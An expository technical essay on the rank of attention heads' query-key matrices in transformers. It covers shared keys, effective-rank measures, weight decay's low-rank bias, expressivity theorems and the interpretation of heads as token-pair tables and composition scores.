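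Mistral-Small-24B, one of the models O'Desky examined, has a d_model of 5,120 and 32 query heads per layer, with a d_head of 128. The heads share eight key matrices, so the sum of their bilinear forms has a rank of at most 8 × 128 = 1,024, rather than the 4,096 that separate key matrices would allow. The stacked key matrix also has only 1,024 rows, so at least 4,096 of the 5,120 directions in a source token's residual stream have no effect on the score that any head in the layer gives that token. On the query side, at least 1,024 directions have no effect on any head's scores. Mistral's rotary position encoding doesn't change these counts, since it rotates queries and keys after the projections.

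The latent attention in DeepSeek's models restricts the keys in another way. A layer first compresses each residual stream vector to a shorter vector of length r, and each head computes its own key from it. In symbols, W_K^h = U^h C, where all heads share the compression C, and the summed matrix becomes

Σ_h (W_Q^h)^T U^h C = [Σ_h (W_Q^h)^T U^h] C.

If all heads compute their keys from the same compressed vector of length r, the sum of their bilinear forms has rank at most r, however many heads there are. In a layer of Mistral's size, for example, a compressed vector of length 512 would limit the sum to rank 512, though each of the 32 heads could still have a different key matrix and a rank of 128. DeepSeek's design computes a small part of the key separately to encode position, and the dimensions of that part add to the limit.

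Whatever the layer's design, the null space of the sum can be larger than the set of directions that every head ignores. In the example from He and colleagues, two heads both respond to the input vector, but their responses cancel in the sum. To find which directions can't affect a layer's scores, one has to use the null spaces of the stacked W_Q and W_K.

### How much of the rank do trained heads use?

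A head of rank 64 might have two strong components and 62 that are too weak to matter. Measures of effective rank try to count the components that matter, but they differ in how they discount the weak ones. Three are in use for query-key matrices:

- The pseudo-rank of Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, is the smallest number of singular values that make up 95% of their sum, divided by the total number.
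- The captured energy in Cordonnier and colleagues is the share of the sum of squared singular values that the largest ones account for.
- The participation ratio in O'Desky is (Σ_r σ_r²)² / Σ_r σ_r⁴. It is 1 if there is a single component and d_head if all d_head components are equally strong.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a head has eight singular values of 10 and fifty-six of 1.

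| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact rank | 64 |
| Components needed for 95% of the sum | 58 |
| Components needed for 95% of the squared sum | 22 |
| Participation ratio | 9.2 |

The head is close to full rank by the first two measures, but its rank by the last measure is only slightly above eight, the number of its strong components.

In the models that O'Desky examined, the participation ratio has a median of 48.5 and is below 2 for fewer than 1% of the heads. For large matrices with independent random entries, it is close to d_head / (1 + 2 d_head/d_model), which is 55 with GPT-2 small's sizes and about 120 for the heads with a d_head of 128. Just over half of the heads in the fourteen models (4,864 of 9,512) have a d_head of 128, so the median would be about 120 if all the weights were random. Training concentrates the strength of a typical head on fewer components, but it still leaves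 dozens of them.

Cordonnier and colleagues found that in BERT-base, the query-key matrices summed over heads are concentrated in a few dimensions, while those of single heads are not. This contrast should also be compared with what random matrices produce. A single head's matrix is the product of two thin matrices, and thin random matrices have nearly equal singular values. The summed matrix is the product of two square matrices, each a stack of the heads' thin ones. Square random matrices have very unequal singular values, and those of their product are even more unequal. In BERT-base, too, only the product of the stacks was low rank, not the stacks themselves. If both stacks are large and random, the top third of the dimensions already holds about 87% of the energy of their product. In BERT-base the top third holds almost all of it, but much of the contrast between single heads and their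 sum would appear without any training.

Their argument for comparing products rather than separate factors also contains an error, the claim that two heads whose queries and keys differ only by a rotation can read perpendicular subspaces. Rotating a query's coordinates leaves the span of the rows of W_Q^h unchanged, so both heads would read the same subspace, and stacking their query matrices would give a rank of 64 rather than 128. We can therefore test for shared directions by comparing the spans of the heads' query matrices and those of their key matrices, and larger weights in a few heads won't look like overlap.

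### Why weight decay favours low rank

One cause of concentration is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In its simplest form, it adds (λ/2)(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) to the loss, where λ sets the strength, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the head index h is omitted. The rest of the loss depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product W_QK, so among all pairs with the same product, training favours the one with the smallest penalty.

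Kobayashi and colleagues use a known bound to find that smallest value. Each singular value of the product satisfies

σ_r = u_r^T W_QK v_r = (W_Q u_r)^T (W_K v_r) ≤ ½(‖W_Q u_r‖² + ‖W_K v_r‖²).

The query directions u_r are perpendicular and have length one, so the terms ‖W_Q u_r‖² add up to at most ‖W_Q‖², and likewise for the keys. Summing over r gives

Σ_r σ_r ≤ ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²).

The left side is the nuclear norm of W_QK. The two sides are equal if row r of W_Q is √σ_r u_r^T and row r of W_K is √σ_r v_r^T, which splits each singular value σ_r evenly between the two matrices. The smallest possible penalty is therefore λ times the nuclear norm.

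A penalty on the sum of the singular values pushes each one down with the same force λ, whatever its size, so it can reduce weak components to zero. A squared penalty on a single unfactored matrix pushes in proportion to the singular value, so the force fades as the component shrinks. Kobayashi and colleagues calculate the difference exactly for a linear regression problem. If the best unpenalised solution has a singular value s, the factored model ends up with s − λ, or zero if s is below λ, and the single matrix ends up with s/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.4 and singular values of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the factored model has 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which lowers its rank by one, while the single matrix has 0.71, 0.43 and 0.21 and keeps its rank.

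The penalty turns into the nuclear norm early in training, so this matters for language models even though developers usually stop before the weights settle. Let G be the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to W_QK. Training in very small steps changes W_Q at the rate −W_K G^T − λW_Q, and W_K at the rate −W_Q G − λW_K. Differentiating W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T with respect to time cancels the terms with G and leaves −2λ times the difference itself. This difference, which measures the imbalance between queries and keys, therefore decays exponentially whatever the task, and once it is gone, the penalty equals the nuclear norm.

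The derivation assumes an idealised optimiser. In practice, developers use AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient step and doesn't come with the same guarantee. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models of 125 million parameters with AdamW and found that stronger decay on the attention weights lowered the pseudo-rank of the query-key matrices, with a noticeable effect at the common setting of 0.1. Perplexity (lower is better) barely changed. With the other layers' decay fixed at 0.1, it was 11.72 without decay on attention, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03.

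They also found that the two sides of the bound are nearly equal in every head of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model. This is evidence that the penalty acted as a nuclear norm there. It isn't evidence that the penalty lowered the rank much, because the two sides can also be equal in a head with 128 equally strong components.

A newer experiment suggests that the usual amount of weight decay has little effect on rank. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open language model. At the default decay of 0.1, the query-key matrices stayed near the full rank that d_head allows, as they did in the finished OLMo-2 model. Raising the decay to 1.0 roughly halved their pseudo-rank but left the OV matrices close to full rank. The derivation applies to both products, so it doesn't explain why the query-key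 matrices are more sensitive.

Models trained with the higher decay also learned new tasks better in later training, and Han and colleagues suggest that low-rank attention may be part of the reason. Their experiments can't separate its effect from the other effects of decay, which also reduced overfitting and made it easier for a linear classifier to read some properties of the text from the models' internal vectors.

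### Rank in the weights and rank on real text

These spectra describe the weights, but the number of components that affect attention in practice also depends on the vectors the head receives. If the columns of a matrix X are the residual stream vectors of a text with n tokens, the head's scores are the entries of X^T W_QK^h X. The rank of this product is at most the smallest of n, d_head and the dimension of the token vectors' span. If all the vectors lay in a ten-dimensional subspace, even a head with 64 equally strong components would produce score tables of rank ten or less.

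This is a realistic concern in the first layer, where the residual stream contains little more than the token embeddings. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a large d_model, the embeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. Later layers write to other directions, so a head's effective rank on real text may rise with depth even if the weights have similar spectra across layers.

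The activations can also change which component affects the score most. Suppose a head has two components with strengths 10 and 1. On real text, the activations typically vary by 0.1 along the first component's query and key directions, and by 1 along the second's. The first component then changes the score by about 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the second by about 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the second has the larger effect despite its lower strength. The participation ratio does not reflect this difference, because it is 1.02 whether we compute it from the strengths or from these contributions.

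We can account for this in all components at once by measuring C, the covariance matrix of the residual stream vectors on real text, and decomposing C^½ W_QK^h C^½ instead of W_QK^h. If query and source vectors vary independently around their means, the squared singular values of this matrix add up to the variance of the score that comes from their interaction. This method chooses the inner product from the data, and the result doesn't change if we stretch the residual stream and compensate in the weights. However, it leaves out the mean query vector, which affects the softmax output, as well as the mean source vector, which doesn't. The mean query gives the head a fixed preference among sources, much as a query bias does, so a head may attend selectively even when its interaction components are weak.

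## Does low rank limit which tokens a head can attend to?

On a text of n tokens, a head's n by n table of scores has a rank of at most d_head, like its query-key matrix. With d_head = 64 and n = 10,000, the head computes a hundred million scores from queries and keys of 64 numbers each. It can therefore produce only a small range of exact attention patterns, but it has much more freedom in choosing which token gets the most attention.

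### Rank before and after the softmax

The attention pattern can have a much higher rank than the scores, up to n. For example, suppose a head with d_head = 1 has queries 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1 on some text, and keys k_j that are all different. Its score table has rank 1. The exponentials of the scores are exp(i k_j) = (exp k_j)^i, so each row of exponentials contains the next power of the same n numbers. This is a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible because the numbers are all different. Dividing each row by its sum doesn't change the rank, so the attention pattern has rank n.

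In models that predict the next token, the attention pattern over n tokens has rank n whatever the weights are, because the mask makes it a triangular matrix with positive entries on the diagonal. This holds even for a head whose query-key matrix is zero, so you can't tell what a head can do from the rank of its pattern.

The rank limit reappears when we take logarithms of the attention weights. Without a mask, log A_ij = s_ij/√d_head − log Z_i, where Z_i is the softmax denominator. Subtracting each row's mean removes log Z_i and leaves a table of rank at most d_head. Conversely, if we can choose the queries and keys freely, a head can produce any positive pattern whose log table has rank at most d_head after this subtraction. A table with n columns whose rows each sum to zero has rank at most n − 1, and almost all patterns reach that rank. A head can therefore match every positive pattern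 exactly only if d_head is at least n − 1.

### The theorem on head size and sequence length

In 2020, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved a theorem with nearly the same threshold for a head as wide as the residual stream (d_head = d_model = d). If d ≥ n and the n token vectors are linearly independent, some choice of weights produces any given positive attention pattern. If d < n, some texts have attention patterns that no weights can produce.

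To prove the first part, let the token vectors be the columns of X. Because they are independent, there is a matrix X† with X†X = I. Write any n by n table T as B^T C, where B and C each have d rows, and set W_Q = B X† and W_K = C X†. The score table X^T W_QK X then equals T. Choosing T_ij = √d log A_ij makes the softmax return A, because the rows of A sum to one.

Their example for the second part has d = 1 and two tokens whose vectors are 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero whatever the weights are, so that token must attend equally to both. The obstacle here is that the residual stream has only one dimension. The test with logarithms shows that a small head size is also an obstacle, however large d_model is.

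The first part of the theorem uses weights chosen for one text and one attention pattern. A trained head uses the same weights on every text, so the theorem doesn't show that a wide head could attend in any desired way in practice. The theorem also concerns exact attention weights, and a narrow head that cannot give a source exactly 0.37 of its attention may still attend mostly to the right source.

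Bhojanapalli and colleagues recommended setting the head size to the sequence length, and they tested different head sizes in versions of BERT-large, a 24-layer language model. The table shows results on SQuAD, a question-answering task scored by overlap with reference answers, and on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| d_model | Heads | d_head | Parameters | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy |
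|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 336M | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 336M | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 32 | 336M | 90.45 | 84.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 32 | 130M | 88.53 | 82.5 |
| 512 | 8 | 64 | 142M | 89.51 | 83.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 128 | 168M | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 512 | 8 | 256 | 218M | 90.33 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 32 | 128 | 319M | 90.95 | 84.9 |

Larger heads do better in both groups, and a model half as wide with 32 large heads matches the best standard model. But the results give little support to sequence length as the threshold. Most of the pre-training used sequences of 128 tokens, yet increasing the head size from 64 to 128 raised the SQuAD score by only 0.09, while increasing it from 128 to 256 raised the score by 0.73. Larger heads also have more parameters and longer value vectors, so the gains need not come from the query-key rank.

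A language modelling experiment also supports this conclusion. The sequences had up to 256 tokens, and each head had only 32 dimensions. Adding more of these heads kept improving a model with a d_model of 256, until it outperformed standard models twice as wide.

Developers have not followed the recommendation. In *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) find that d_model grew from 512 in the original Transformer to 16,384 in Gopher, a 2021 language model, while d_head only grew from 64 to 128.

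### Which keys can win

A query q gives the most attention to the source whose key has the largest dot product (score) with q. If a key is a weighted average of other keys, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't be higher than all of them. A source can therefore receive more attention than every other source only if its key is a vertex (a corner) of the convex hull of the keys. Every source whose key is a vertex does receive the most attention for some query.

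With d_head = 1, the keys are points on a line, so their convex hull has only two endpoints. In the toy head from the first section, the keys at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1, −1 and 0. Position 3 has the middle key, so it can never receive more attention than both of the others. In a text of any length, only the source with the largest key or the one with the smallest key can receive more attention than every other source.

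A second dimension removes this limit. If the n keys lie on a circle, each is a vertex of their convex hull, and a query pointing toward a key gives that key the highest score. A head of rank 2 can therefore pick out any single token from a text of any length.

The drawback is the size of the margin, meaning the difference between the best and the second-best score. Suppose the keys are evenly spaced around the circle, and let β be the score of a perfect match after division by √d_head. The nearest rivals are at an angle of 2π/n, so the margin is

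β (1 − cos(2π/n)) ≈ 2π²β/n².

With 1,000 keys, a margin of 5 requires a β of about 253,000, and the highest-scoring key then gets about 98.7% of the attention. If queries and keys were equally long, each would need a length of about 600 to reach this score, while a two-dimensional vector whose entries have variance 1 typically has a length of about 1.4. The head would also have to compute directions very precisely, since turning the query by more than 0.18 degrees gives a neighbouring key the highest score.

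### How much room 64 dimensions give

In high dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors in 64 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125. A set of 1,000 such vectors has about 500,000 pairs, and the closest pair typically has a dot product of about 0.54. If the keys point in these directions and each query points in the direction of its target key, then β = 12 gives every target a margin of at least about 12 × 0.46 = 5.5.

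The number of rivals matters as well as the margin, because 999 weak rivals can together receive a lot of attention. If x is the dot product with a random rival, the average of exp(βx) is approximately exp(β²/128), or about 3.1 for β = 12. The rivals then add up to about 3,100, while the target has exp(12) ≈ 163,000, so the target receives about 98% of the attention. Random queries and keys with entries of variance 1 have a length of about 8, so a perfect match gives β = 8 × 8/√64 = 8. Making both vectors about 22% longer raises β to 12.

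The necessary head size grows only logarithmically with the text length n. If both d_head and β are suitable multiples of log n, the target's softmax term still dominates the sum of the other n − 1 terms.

Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, prove a similar result for whole attention patterns. They fix a head's weights and ask whether some input can make it produce a given sparse pattern, in which each position attends to at most k positions and is attended to by at most k. For n positions and a fixed accuracy, a head size proportional to k² log n is enough. The proof factors the table of desired scores into queries and keys with n entries each, then compresses both with the same random projection, which approximately preserves all their dot products.

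In simulations with 512 to 3,072 tokens, the head size this method needed did grow logarithmically. In one example with 512 tokens and one target per position, 300 dimensions were enough, whereas the theorem's formula gives about 3,400. Only half of the 300 dimensions affect the scores, so the query-key matrix has rank 150.

This theorem measures accuracy by the ratios between attention weights. In the example, each unwanted weight has to be less than 0.15 times the target's. The construction is designed to give the target a score about 3.3 above the others, so the target gets about 27 times as much attention as a typical other token. With 511 other tokens, the target still receives only about 5% of the total attention. For it to receive most of the attention, the permitted ratio has to shrink in proportion to 1/n, and the bound then grows like the cube of log n. The estimate for random vectors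 suggests that this bound is larger than necessary.

The proof by Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixes the text and chooses weights to suit it, while the proof by Likhosherstov and colleagues fixes the weights and chooses residual stream vectors to suit them. In a trained model, earlier layers have to produce suitable vectors with their own weights, and neither proof shows that they do.

### Attending to several sources at once

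A head may need to spread its attention evenly over several tokens, which is harder at low rank than attending mostly to one. Suppose a rank-2 head has four keys in a plane, at the vertices of a convex quadrilateral. The head can give any one of them the highest score. But if two opposite keys have the same score s, the point where the diagonals cross also has score s, so at least one of the other two keys scores s or more. The head therefore can't give two opposite keys equal scores that are higher than both of the others.

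To single out any set of q sources, 2q dimensions are enough if numbers can have any size. Give source j the key (j, j², …, j^{2q}). For a set T of q sources, consider the polynomial

−∏_{i in T} (t − i)².

This polynomial is zero at the members of T and −1 or lower at every other whole number. Its non-constant coefficients form a query whose scores equal these values up to a constant, which does not affect the softmax. Scaling up the query makes the margin as large as desired. However, the numbers grow quickly, and with q = 3 and 1,000 sources, the keys contain entries up to 10^18.

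*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies this task as "sparse averaging", in which each position names q others and must output the average of their vectors. With unlimited precision, the paper's construction also places the keys at the corners of a cyclic polytope, as the keys above are, and needs a head size proportional to the sum of q and the dimension of the averaged vectors. With limited precision, it builds the keys from random binary vectors, and the q in that sum becomes q log n for a text of n tokens. The paper also proves that the head size times the number of bits per entry must grow at least in proportion to q. The required head size therefore depends much more on how many positions a head has to select together than on the length of the text.

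### Where rank does limit a head

The constructions so far used conveniently placed keys and a query chosen to fit its target. Amsel and colleagues study a task in which the sources and the query are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the head has to output the source closest to the query. A single head of rank d can do this for any number of sources. On a unit sphere, the closest point has the largest dot product with the query, so the query-key matrix only needs to be a large multiple of the identity.

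A head of rank r compares the points along only r directions. When d is large, two random sources are nearly perpendicular to the query, and which one is closer depends on small differences spread over all d coordinates. A head that compares half of the coordinates chooses the closer of two sources about 75% of the time, by the standard formula for the probability that two correlated normal variables have the same sign.

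Adding heads compensates poorly for low rank. Amsel and colleagues prove that, with two sources, a layer of rank-r heads needs on the order of (d/r)^{1/ε} heads to achieve a squared error of ε. If ε is below a constant times 1/d, the number of heads grows exponentially with d − r. The bound holds even if each head's attention weights can be any function of the full query and the r-dimensional projections of the sources, and even if the OV matrices have full rank. A different score function or position encoding would therefore not help if it still depends on the sources only through the same r directions.

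The proof relies on symmetry. The target function depends equally on all directions in space, while each head depends on only a few. If we expand both in the same basis functions, each head can match only a small fraction of the target function at each level of detail.

Adding a second layer can compensate for low rank, at least when there are two sources. A random rank-1 head chooses the closer source slightly more than half the time, so a majority vote over a large number of such heads would find it. A single attention layer can't take this vote because it outputs a mixture of the two sources, but a second layer can if each source also has a label that lets the layer count the votes. This takes a number of heads proportional to d³/ε². Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no low-rank Transformer of fixed size, however deep, solves the task for every number of sources.

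They also trained standard Transformers, with feed-forward layers and normalisation, on sets of 16 random points in 64 dimensions. For each point, the model had to return the farthest other point, since the closest would have been the point itself. One-layer models learned the task accurately only with full-rank heads (rank 64). Even 128 heads of rank 32 failed, although they have 64 times as many query-key parameters as a single full-rank head. The full-rank heads learned query-key matrices very close to a negative multiple of the identity, with a factor above 1,000 in magnitude. Additional layers helped the low-rank models but did not make them as accurate as the full-rank ones, and in two-layer models the errors of low-rank heads grew with the number of points. The later version of the study, *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, stresses that adding heads under the usual rule for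 head size can severely reduce accuracy on such tasks.

The same limit appears in the in-context regression task of Kuang and colleagues, where the number of examples was twice the dimension of each vector. In one comparison, a standard model with eight heads failed even at a d_model of 512, where d_head is 64. A model of the same width with a single head of rank 512 learned the task. Eight heads with full-rank structured matrices learned it at a width of only 256, where a single full-rank head did not yet succeed. Multiple heads are therefore still useful when rank does not constrain them.

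It is unclear how far these results apply to language. Amsel and colleagues note that their proofs depend on inputs without preferred directions, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. Kuang and colleagues observe that the low-rank bottleneck doesn't seem to harm language modelling.

### Limits that more rank would not remove

Some tasks are hard for a head because each attention score depends on only two positions. Sanford and colleagues compare two tasks on sequences of n whole numbers. In the first, the output at each position must indicate whether the number there and some other number in the sequence add up to a multiple of M. One head with a dimension of 3 can do this for any sequence length.

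The solution again places the keys on a circle. A small network turns each number x into an angle θ = 2πx/M. With the query (cos θ_i, sin θ_i) and the key (cos θ_j, −sin θ_j), the score is proportional to cos(θ_i + θ_j), which is largest when x_i + x_j is a multiple of M. An added blank token gives the head somewhere to attend if there is no match. As before, the scale has to grow with the square of the number of positions on the circle, here M, so the number of bits needed to represent it grows only with log M.

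In the second task, each position must report whether two other numbers complete a triple that adds up to a multiple of M. For a single layer, the product of the head size, the number of heads and the bits per entry must grow almost in proportion to n. The proof shows that a smaller layer would let two people, each with part of the input, check whether two sets overlap by exchanging fewer bits than that check is known to require. The score of source j depends only on x_i and x_j, so it can't reflect whether the third number occurs elsewhere, even if the query-key matrix has full rank.

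If the two other numbers are always next to each other, two layers with a head size of 3 are enough. The first layer adds neighbouring numbers, and the second checks for a matching pair. Sanford and colleagues suggest that language models may link a subject, verb and object in a similar way, by first combining two of them. For triples without this kind of structure, they conjecture that even several layers aren't enough unless the model's size grows with the sequence length.

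*Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit set by the number of heads. On a selection task defined on the arrows of a directed graph, a one-layer attention-only model with a single head fails whenever the graph contains a cycle, regardless of the model's width and precision. Two heads of constant width can solve the task on every directed graph.

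### Dividing a fixed number of dimensions among heads

A layer with a fixed total of H × d_head key dimensions can have a few wide heads or many narrow ones. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) analyses how many relations between items such a layer can store. The relations form a graph, and an idealised attention layer has to recover the right connections in every context. If the item vectors are compressed, many relations share the same directions and interfere with each other. Splitting the dimensions among many small heads reduces this interference, so the layer can separate more relations.

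Amsel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for nearest-neighbour search, where one wide head is best. The conclusions differ because a layer can divide a list of separate relations among its heads, but finding the nearest point is a single comparison that depends on all directions at once. Language modelling probably involves many separate relations, which would explain why heads of 64 or 128 dimensions have remained adequate as models and texts have grown.

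Matching arbitrary attention weights exactly takes about as many dimensions as there are tokens, but no known task of a language model requires this. A rank of 2 or more hardly restricts which key can get the highest score, provided that the keys are in suitable positions. In practice, rank affects the margin between the highest score and the others. With few dimensions, many keys have to lie close together, and separating them requires large scores and precise queries. If a trained head confuses two tokens, a direct check is to project the difference between their residual stream vectors through W_K^h and compare the result with the queries the head actually receives.

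## Can a head be read as a table of token pairs?

A vocabulary is finite, and a first-layer head reads little more than token embeddings, so we can list every score that its query-key matrix can produce. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, with d_model rows and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Then

T = W_E^T W_QK^h W_E

is a table with one row and one column per token, and its entry T_ab is the score that token a, at the receiving position, gives to token b at the source. In the first layer, layer normalisation does not get in the way, because we can apply it to every column of W_E beforehand. The table leaves out any effect of position.

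### How many entries a head can choose

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, T has 2.5 billion entries, but it is the product of two thin matrices, (W_Q^h W_E)^T and W_K^h W_E, which hold one query and one key per token. For d_head = 64, these matrices contain 2 × 64 × 50,000 = 6.4 million numbers, about one for every 390 entries of T. Most of the free parameters behind these numbers are in the embeddings, which all heads share. A head in GPT-2 small has only 98,304 query and key weights of its own.

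The head therefore can't set the entries independently. If the keys are fixed, each row depends only on its token's query, which has 64 numbers. Once we choose a token's scores for 64 sources with linearly independent keys, those scores determine its scores for the other 49,936.

In a small example, a head with d_head = 1 has to link three professions to their workplaces. It can do this by giving "doctor" and "pilot" a query of 2 and their workplaces a key of 2, and giving "chef" a query of −2 and its workplace a key of −2.

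| | hospital | airport | kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| pilot | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| chef | −4 | −4 | 4 |

The three wanted pairs have a score of 4, but so do doctor–airport and pilot–hospital. No other choice of numbers avoids this problem, because two of the three queries must have the same sign, and so must their matching keys, which makes the scores of the two crossed pairs positive. The product of the two crossed scores equals the product of the two wanted scores, here 16. With the wanted scores held at 4, lowering one crossed score to 1 would raise the other to 16.

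With d_head = 2, the head can place the three pairs 120 degrees apart, which gives the wanted pairs a score of 4 and all the others −2. At realistic head sizes the unwanted scores are smaller but still not zero, because even in 64 dimensions random keys are only nearly perpendicular.

### Skip-trigrams

A second table, W_U W_OV^h W_E, gives the change in each output token's logit when the head puts all its attention on a given source token. Here W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, the two tables together describe everything the head does with token identity.

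Elhage and colleagues trained such models and searched both tables for large entries. They call the patterns they found skip-trigrams, which have the form "source … destination, next token". For example, when the current token is "K" and "Israel" occurs earlier, one head raises the probability of "nes", which continues "Knesset".

Most heads mainly copy. Attending to a token raises the probability of predicting that same token, and the query-key table restricts this to places where the token would be a plausible continuation. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model are copying heads. Some specialise in names that the tokenizer splits when no space precedes them. For example, "Ralph" is one token after a space, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". From "R", the head attends back to the whole name and predicts "alph".

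Elhage and colleagues selected the examples in the article, but they also published the largest entries for several models without selection. A small entry is harder to interpret than a large one. A head may give a pair a score near zero because another head already attends to the same token and has the same effect.

### Why "keep … in bay" becomes more likely

These tables also explain some errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors but did not measure how much they reduced the model's accuracy.

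The cause is the division of work between the QK and OV circuits. The head's contribution to an output token's logit is

(attention from destination to source) × (effect of source on output).

Suppose that "in" and "at" each give "keep" half of their attention, and that full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". All four combinations of preposition and output then gain 2. The preposition affects only the attention weight, which scales the OV effect on every output by the same factor. The head can therefore change how strongly "keep" acts after each preposition, but not which continuation "keep" favours.

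The "keep … in bay" error would remain even if both tables had full rank. In the query-key table, "in"–"keep" and "at"–"keep" are both wanted entries, so there is no unwanted score to remove. In the table of professions, by contrast, the error was in the scores, and one more dimension fixed it. A second head would fix the "keep … in bay" error, because one head could attend to "keep" only from "in" and raise "mind", and the other could attend to it only from "at" and raise "bay". The model can also correct part of the error through the direct path from embedding to output, which can learn that "bay" is more common after "at" than after "in".

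### Comparing rows

Searching T for its largest entries can be misleading, since adding a constant to all of a query's scores has no effect on attention. In this example, the scores are already divided by √d_head:

| Query | Raw scores | Centred scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 11, 10 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| B | 3, −1, −2 | 3, −1, −2 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 |

Every raw score of query A is higher than every raw score of query B, but B has the strong preference. Subtracting each row's mean makes this visible. The exponential of a centred score is that source's weight divided by the geometric mean of the weights in the row.

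Centring takes only one change to the calculation. If ē is the mean of all the token embeddings e_b, then

T_ab − mean_b T_ab = e_a^T W_QK^h (e_b − ē),

so it is enough to subtract the mean embedding on the key side. The mean embedding has to stay on the query side, where it gives the head a fixed preference among sources.

An unweighted mean gives a rare token as much weight as a comma, so weighting tokens by their frequency in text can be better.

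### What changes in the second layer

A second-layer head reads a residual stream that includes the output of the first layer. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring layer normalisation, the vector at position i is e_i + a_i, where e_i is now the embedding of the token at that position and

a_i = Σ_g Σ_m A_im^g W_OV^g e_m

is the sum of what the first-layer heads g wrote there. Because the score is bilinear, it splits into four parts:

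s_ij = e_i^T W_QK^h e_j + a_i^T W_QK^h e_j + e_i^T W_QK^h a_j + a_i^T W_QK^h a_j.

- The direct term e_i^T W_QK^h e_j comes from the same kind of token table as before.
- The query-composed term a_i^T W_QK^h e_j compares what earlier heads wrote at the receiving position with the source token.
- The key-composed term e_i^T W_QK^h a_j compares the receiving token with what earlier heads wrote at the source.
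- The doubly composed term a_i^T W_QK^h a_j compares earlier outputs at both positions.

Each part is still a sum of table entries. Written out for a single earlier head g, the key-composed term is

Σ_m A_jm^g e_i^T (W_QK^h W_OV^g) e_m.

The matrix W_E^T W_QK^h W_OV^g W_E is again a fixed table over pairs of tokens, with rank at most d_head. Its entries link the receiving token at position i to the tokens at positions m, from which head g moved information to the source position j. The attention weights A_jm^g depend on the text, so the score between positions i and j no longer depends only on the tokens at those two positions.

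The number of tables grows quickly. With 12 heads in the first layer, the residual stream is a sum of 13 contributions, so each second-layer head has 13² = 169 pairs of contributions. By the last layer of GPT-2 small, the contributions are the token and position embeddings, the outputs of 132 heads and those of 11 feed-forward layers. These 145 contributions form 21,025 pairs, even if we don't trace any of them further back. The feed-forward outputs are nonlinear, so they have no exact expansion into token tables.

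### Measuring composition from the weights

To find out which of these combinations could matter, Elhage and colleagues compare the size of the matrix product with the sizes of its factors. For a later head h and an earlier head g, the composition scores are

Queries: ‖(W_QK^h)^T W_OV^g‖ / (‖W_QK^h‖ ‖W_OV^g‖)

Keys: ‖W_QK^h W_OV^g‖ / (‖W_QK^h‖ ‖W_OV^g‖)

where ‖·‖² is again the sum of squared entries. A similar score for values replaces W_QK^h with W_OV^h, and measures what the later head moves rather than where it attends.

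They subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape. If the two factors are randomly oriented relative to each other, the expected squared norm of their product is ‖W_QK^h‖² ‖W_OV^g‖² / d_model. The baseline is therefore close to 1/√d_model, or 0.036 for d_model = 768, whatever the rank of the heads.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" included a figure of a two-layer model that showed substantial composition only through keys, and only with one first-layer head. The figure was later corrected because the software had reordered the matrix product to save time, using an identity that holds for traces and nonzero eigenvalues but not for norms. The corrected figure still shows the strong composition through keys, but it shows more composition elsewhere. Two of the second-layer heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

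Even when computed correctly, the score is hard to interpret. If the later head reads exactly the 64 dimensions the earlier head writes to, with equal strength in each, the score is only 1/√64 = 0.125. If each head has a single dominant component and the two are aligned, the score is close to 1, even though the heads share only one direction.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose an alternative that leaves out the strengths and adds up the squared cosines of the principal angles between the space one head writes to and the space the other reads from. The result is 0 for perpendicular spaces and 64 for identical ones. For random spaces in GPT-2 small, their formula gives a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.1.

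The new measure and the composition score agree well overall but not on the head pairs they rank highest. For links through keys in GPT-2 small, their rank correlation is 0.84 across all pairs but −0.11 among pairs that either measure places in its top 3%. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested which ranking better picks out 36 heads that earlier research had linked to completing sentences with the right name. For links through keys, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.45 for the new measure and 0.35 for the composition score. A random ranking would get about 0.25, since the 36 heads are a quarter of the total.

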